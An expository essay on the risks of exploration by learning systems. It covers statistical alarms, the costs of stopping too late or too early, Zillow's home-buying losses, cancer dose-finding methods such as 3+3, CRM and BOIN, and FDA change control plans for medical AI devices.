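A gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The hospital can therefore check after every patient and stop the system if the total reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever stopping it by mistake. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives the general result, Ville's inequality.

The guarantee fails if its assumptions don't hold. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested alarms of this kind on real streams of forecasts, and one type went off in all 135 runs at every threshold. The damage came from the system's automatic response to the alarms. The paper recommends counting how often an alarm goes off on clean data, and evaluating the response separately. A needless return to random prompts does little harm in a reminder app, but a needless change of drug might harm a patient.

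An operator can also match the response to the size of the problem. *AgentX* (2026) describes an industrial recommender system that blocks a change if it causes severe deterioration, sends moderate cases to a person, and records shifts in less important measures without acting on them. Its designers wanted to avoid discarding good changes because of noise.

*Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) analyses a rule that blocks a launch when the expected loss is too high. An imprecise test raises the calculated loss, so the rule blocks harmless changes more often and the team has to collect more data. Such a rule would be most likely to block a learning system in its first weeks, when there are few results and they are least precise.

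### Stopping too late

If the hospital's system helps only 60% of patients, the gambler needs about 135 patients on average to reach $20. By then, about 14 fewer patients will have benefited than if the hospital had kept using a treatment that helps 70%.

That calculation assumes that each result is known immediately. If the hospital treats ten patients a week and learns each result after six months, another 260 people will have started treatment before the alarm sounds, and about 26 more of them will not benefit. The delay nearly triples the harm under the same statistical rule.

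Pocock noted that in cancer trials a tumour's response can take weeks to appear. He suggested waiting a fixed period, such as three months, before counting each patient's result. This makes the comparison fair, but more patients join the trial during the wait, and an exposure limit would cap their number.

### Why an early dip can end a project

The losses from learning usually come before the gains. A bank's learner might earn $10,000 less than the old system in its first month, $4,000 less in its second, $2,000 more in its third and $5,000 more in every month after that. It would be ahead overall from the sixth month and would have earned an extra $33,000 by the end of the year. But a manager who reviewed the project after three months would see a total loss of $12,000 and might well cancel it.

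Even without a real dip in performance, chance can make a new system look worse than the old one. If a hospital's standard drug helps 70% of patients and a new system helps 75%, the system still has a 21% chance of helping 13 or fewer of its first 20 patients. A hospital that expected at least 14 would then drop the better option.

A cancelled system produces no more results, so if the cancellation was a mistake, nobody finds out. A manager who wrongly cancels a system makes the same mistake as a greedy system that drops a good drug after one failure. Keeping a bad system is usually an easier mistake to correct, because the losses keep appearing in the accounts.

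The cumulative limits used in conservative exploration are also tightest at the start, before the learner has built up an allowance. An operator can provide an initial allowance by deciding beforehand how large a loss it will accept and when it will review the project. If the bank in the example had set a learning budget of $15,000 and a review after six months, it would have kept the system.

Early trouble can, however, reflect a real fault. AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Such devices are generally locked, so these failures provide little evidence about exploration, but they show why a hospital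 might take a bad first month seriously.

### Zillow's home-buying business

In November 2021 the US property company Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers, which bought homes to renovate and resell and depended on forecasting their sale prices. Zillow Group (2021) reported that its homes division had lost $422 million before tax in three months, including a write-down of about $304 million on homes it had bought for more than it now expected to get. The company forecast further losses of $240–265 million the next quarter and planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce.

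Zillow had bought homes much faster than it could sell them. According to Michigan Public (2021), it bought 9,680 homes in the quarter and sold only 3,032, so it added more than 6,600 homes to its stock before it knew what they would sell for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to large investors for roughly $2.8 billion, and that Zillow announced the closure a day after this became public.

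Those figures imply an average price of $400,000 per home. The write-down was about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter, or 8% of that price. The same average error would have cost $3 million on 100 homes, and about $95 million if Zillow had bought only as many homes as it sold.

Zillow's failure was one of forecasting at scale. The company bought homes because it expected to profit from them, not to find out what would happen, so the case is not evidence that exploration is dangerous. It does show how a company reacts when it cannot predict its losses. Zillow had $3.2 billion in cash and investments, so it could have continued for some time. In a statement quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, Zillow said that making the business consistently profitable would take too much capital and make its earnings too volatile.

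### The argument that risk keeps learners out

Garcelon and colleagues regard the lack of guarantees during learning as a major obstacle in several fields. In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A learner has to try actions whose effects it does not know.
2. Some of those actions will do harm.
3. Nobody can limit that harm in advance.
4. Operators and regulators will not accept harm that nobody can limit.
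5. Learners therefore stay out of use.

Most learners do have to try uncertain actions, although small investors and news sites with very varied readers may be exceptions.

Some trials will turn out badly, but the harm depends on the setting. A useless reminder from Oralytics does far less harm than an insulin overdose.

Budget caps and conservative exploration can limit financial losses, but they offer much less protection against a rare, fatal reaction. The argument that nobody can limit the harm from exploration is therefore strongest for new drugs and doses, and weak for most marketing.

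Regulators and hospitals also sometimes accept a risk of serious harm. Researchers running phase I cancer trials, which look for the right dose of a new drug, decide in advance what risk of severe side effects is acceptable. This is often between 20% and 35%, and sometimes as high as 40%, according to *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019). The acceptable level depends on the disease and on what other treatments are available. Utah likewise let Doctronic's system renew prescriptions before anyone had ruled out rare harms.

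Learning systems are already common in marketing. Kuaishou, for example, uses its bidding system HOBA for all its advertisements. Learning systems are much rarer in medicine, but cost, legal liability or a lack of benefit could explain that just as well as the risk of unsafe exploration. Even if a system were safe, an operator might decide that a gain as small as the one from exploration in Alibaba's SORL was not worth the trouble.

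Exploration risk led researchers to train insulin advisers on simulated patients, and led some of Alibaba's researchers to go back to training on records. In both cases, the risk changed what the system learned from but didn't stop the project.

### A learning method for cancer doses

Cancer researchers have had a learning method for choosing doses since 1990, so phase I trials are a long-running test of the argument that unsafe exploration holds back learning systems.

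The traditional method, called 3+3, follows a fixed rule. Doctors give three patients a low dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose. If two or more patients at a dose have severe side effects, the trial stops, and the next lower dose becomes the recommended maximum. The rule uses only the results at the current dose.

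The continual reassessment method (CRM) uses all the results so far. Before the trial, doctors estimate the risk of a severe side effect at each dose. In one common version, the method then adjusts every estimate with a single number, a:

estimated risk = (starting estimate)ᵃ.

The parameter a starts at 1. It falls when a patient has severe side effects, which raises the estimated risk at every dose, and it rises when a patient avoids them, which lowers the estimated risk. Each new patient gets the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

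In the following example the target is 25%, so the first patient gets dose 3. Neither of the first two patients has a severe side effect. The figures are based on a normal starting distribution for the logarithm of a, with mean 0 and variance 1.34. This common choice gives the starting estimates little weight.

| Dose | Starting estimate | After the first patient (a = 1.55) | After the second patient (a = 2.17) |
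|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | less than 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | 25% | 12% | 5% |
| 4 | 40% | 24% | 14% |
| 5 | 55% | 40% | 27% |

The second patient gets dose 4, and the third gets dose 5, the highest. Two good results have halved the estimated risk of a dose nobody has taken. A 3+3 trial starting from dose 1 could not give anyone dose 5 before the thirteenth patient.

### The limits that statisticians added

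According to *Adaptive trial designs*, safety concerns about the original continual reassessment method (CRM) led to several improvements, such as starting below the dose that doctors consider most likely to be right. Wheeler and colleagues give the example of the Viola trial in leukaemia, where the best guess was the fourth of seven doses and the team started with the third.

Another limit forbids skipping an untested dose, but it would not have helped in the example, where the dose rose by only one level at a time. A stricter rule would have kept the third patient on dose 4. Under that rule, doctors choose the dose whose estimate is closest to the target without exceeding it, and the estimate for dose 5 is still too high at 27%. Doctors can also treat several patients at each dose before raising it. Each of these limits makes the trial safer but may delay finding the right dose.

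With sensible limits, the learning method may be safer than the rule it replaces. Love, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials*, cite simulations in which the 3+3 rule gave more patients either too much of a drug or too little for it to work. They wrote the paper to promote methods like the CRM, but Wheeler and colleagues also cite many comparisons in which the CRM was more likely to find the right dose.

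### How many trials used it

Model-based designs, of which the CRM is the best known, spread very slowly. Love and colleagues report that these designs accounted for 1.6% of phase I trials published from 1991 to 2006 and 6.4% from 2012 to 2014. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) examined cancer trials published from 2020 to 2022. About 74% of those that raised doses in steps still used 3+3. Only about 10% used a model-based design or a simpler relative, known as a model-assisted design.

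*Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of trial plans from 2021 to 2024 in which the share using the 3+3 design had fallen to 40%. The share using the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), a model-assisted design, had reached 32%. *Impact of FDA Project Optimus Guidance on Design of Early-Phase Clinical Trials*, a summary by Subbiah, one of the review's authors, reports that the share of Bayesian designs among the review's 367 trials rose from 48% to 75% over the period.

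Part of the jump comes from comparing different kinds of trial. The later review covered plans for company-sponsored trials, while Li and colleagues covered published results from companies and universities. In a review of trial plans from 2017 to 2023, only 19% used a model-based or model-assisted design. The rise within the 2021–2024 review still suggests a real change.

With BOIN, statisticians calculate the decision rules before the trial begins. With a target of 25% and the usual settings, doctors raise the dose if no more than about 20% of patients at the current dose have had a severe side effect, lower it if about 30% or more have, and otherwise keep it the same. They can print the rules as a table and see in advance how any result will affect the dose. With the CRM, a statistician has to update the model after each group of patients.

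### What held the method back

Love and colleagues surveyed clinicians, statisticians and trial staff about the obstacles to using model-based designs. Of the 79 respondents, 57% cited a lack of training, 53% the lead investigator's preference for 3+3, and 50% a lack of resources to design the study before it was funded. More than 20% believed that regulators preferred 3+3, although in drug companies' experience, regulators readily accepted the alternatives.

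Among other concerns, some respondents feared that a model-based design would not select a safe dose, but the most common complaint in their written comments was that such trials had been slower or larger. The survey may understate this fear, because investigators may prefer 3+3 for safety reasons. Love and colleagues note that doctors often describe it as safe and conservative. The respondents were also already interested in model-based designs, and only 40% of those invited replied.

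Most trials went on using 3+3 for years after the limits were added, which suggests that fear of rapid escalation was not the main obstacle. Uptake of newer designs rose after researchers had an easier method and the FDA formally recognised BOIN in 2021 as suitable for finding the maximum tolerated dose. Riviere and colleagues caution that nobody can separate the effect of this recognition from that of convenient software. They add that researchers have tested many newer designs mainly in simulations and have rarely shown an advantage in real trials, which gives doctors another reason to hesitate.

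Rejecting a learning method does not end exploration. Patients in a 3+3 trial still receive doses whose effects nobody knows. Doctors were choosing between two ways of experimenting, and they mostly chose the one they understood.

### How few AI devices have change plans

Few device makers use the FDA's predetermined change control plans, which allow them to update medical AI products without experimenting on patients. This suggests that exploration is not the main obstacle in medical AI.

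*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with differing levels of experience could generally obtain a plan, and concluded that "there remain unidentified barriers". Their study therefore provides no evidence that fear of exploration was one of those barriers.

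Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), but *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, 2025) found only 15 AI devices with plans up to the end of that year. The researchers probably used different lists or definitions. Even by the highest count, five devices in six had no plan. The plans are also new. The FDA authorised the first one in this group in late 2023 and issued its final guidance in December 2024.

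A typical use involves no exploration. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. Its maker retrained the locked system under a plan that required the new version to meet the original accuracy standards. The maker also had to compare the two versions' results across patient groups before release. No patient received a different diagnosis just so the software could learn from the result.

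### Whether an approved device can keep learning

Traditional device rules keep out most systems that change by themselves. Carvalho explains that the rules require a device to stay in its approved form, so software that changes without its maker's supervision no longer matches the version the regulator assessed. The regulator cannot review a version that does not exist yet, whether the software experiments on patients or only learns from the results of ordinary care, so the problem is broader than exploration.

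The iLet insulin pump, which keeps adapting its doses to the user, is close to an exception. But its maker fixes how it adapts, so the regulator could assess this in advance. The pump also aims each dose at the user's current needs, rather than giving an unusual dose to see what happens. Its approval shows that regulators can accept a device that keeps learning about its user, but not that they would accept one that experiments freely.

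Opinion surveys on medical AI point to other concerns. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* summarises 761 responses to a UK consultation that ended in February 2026. Respondents raised unclear liability, fragmented data, weak clinical evidence, poor monitoring after release and a lack of trust. Among industry respondents, 65% found current regulation too restrictive to some degree, while 77% of respondents from the public found it too loose.

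The commission also found that regulation was "not well suited to iterative and adaptive AI systems", but the concerns that HTN reports do not include exploration. This is only weak evidence that exploration doesn't matter, because the consultation covered medical AI in general, and most devices now in use never explore. Someone who had considered building a learning system and dropped the idea might answer differently.
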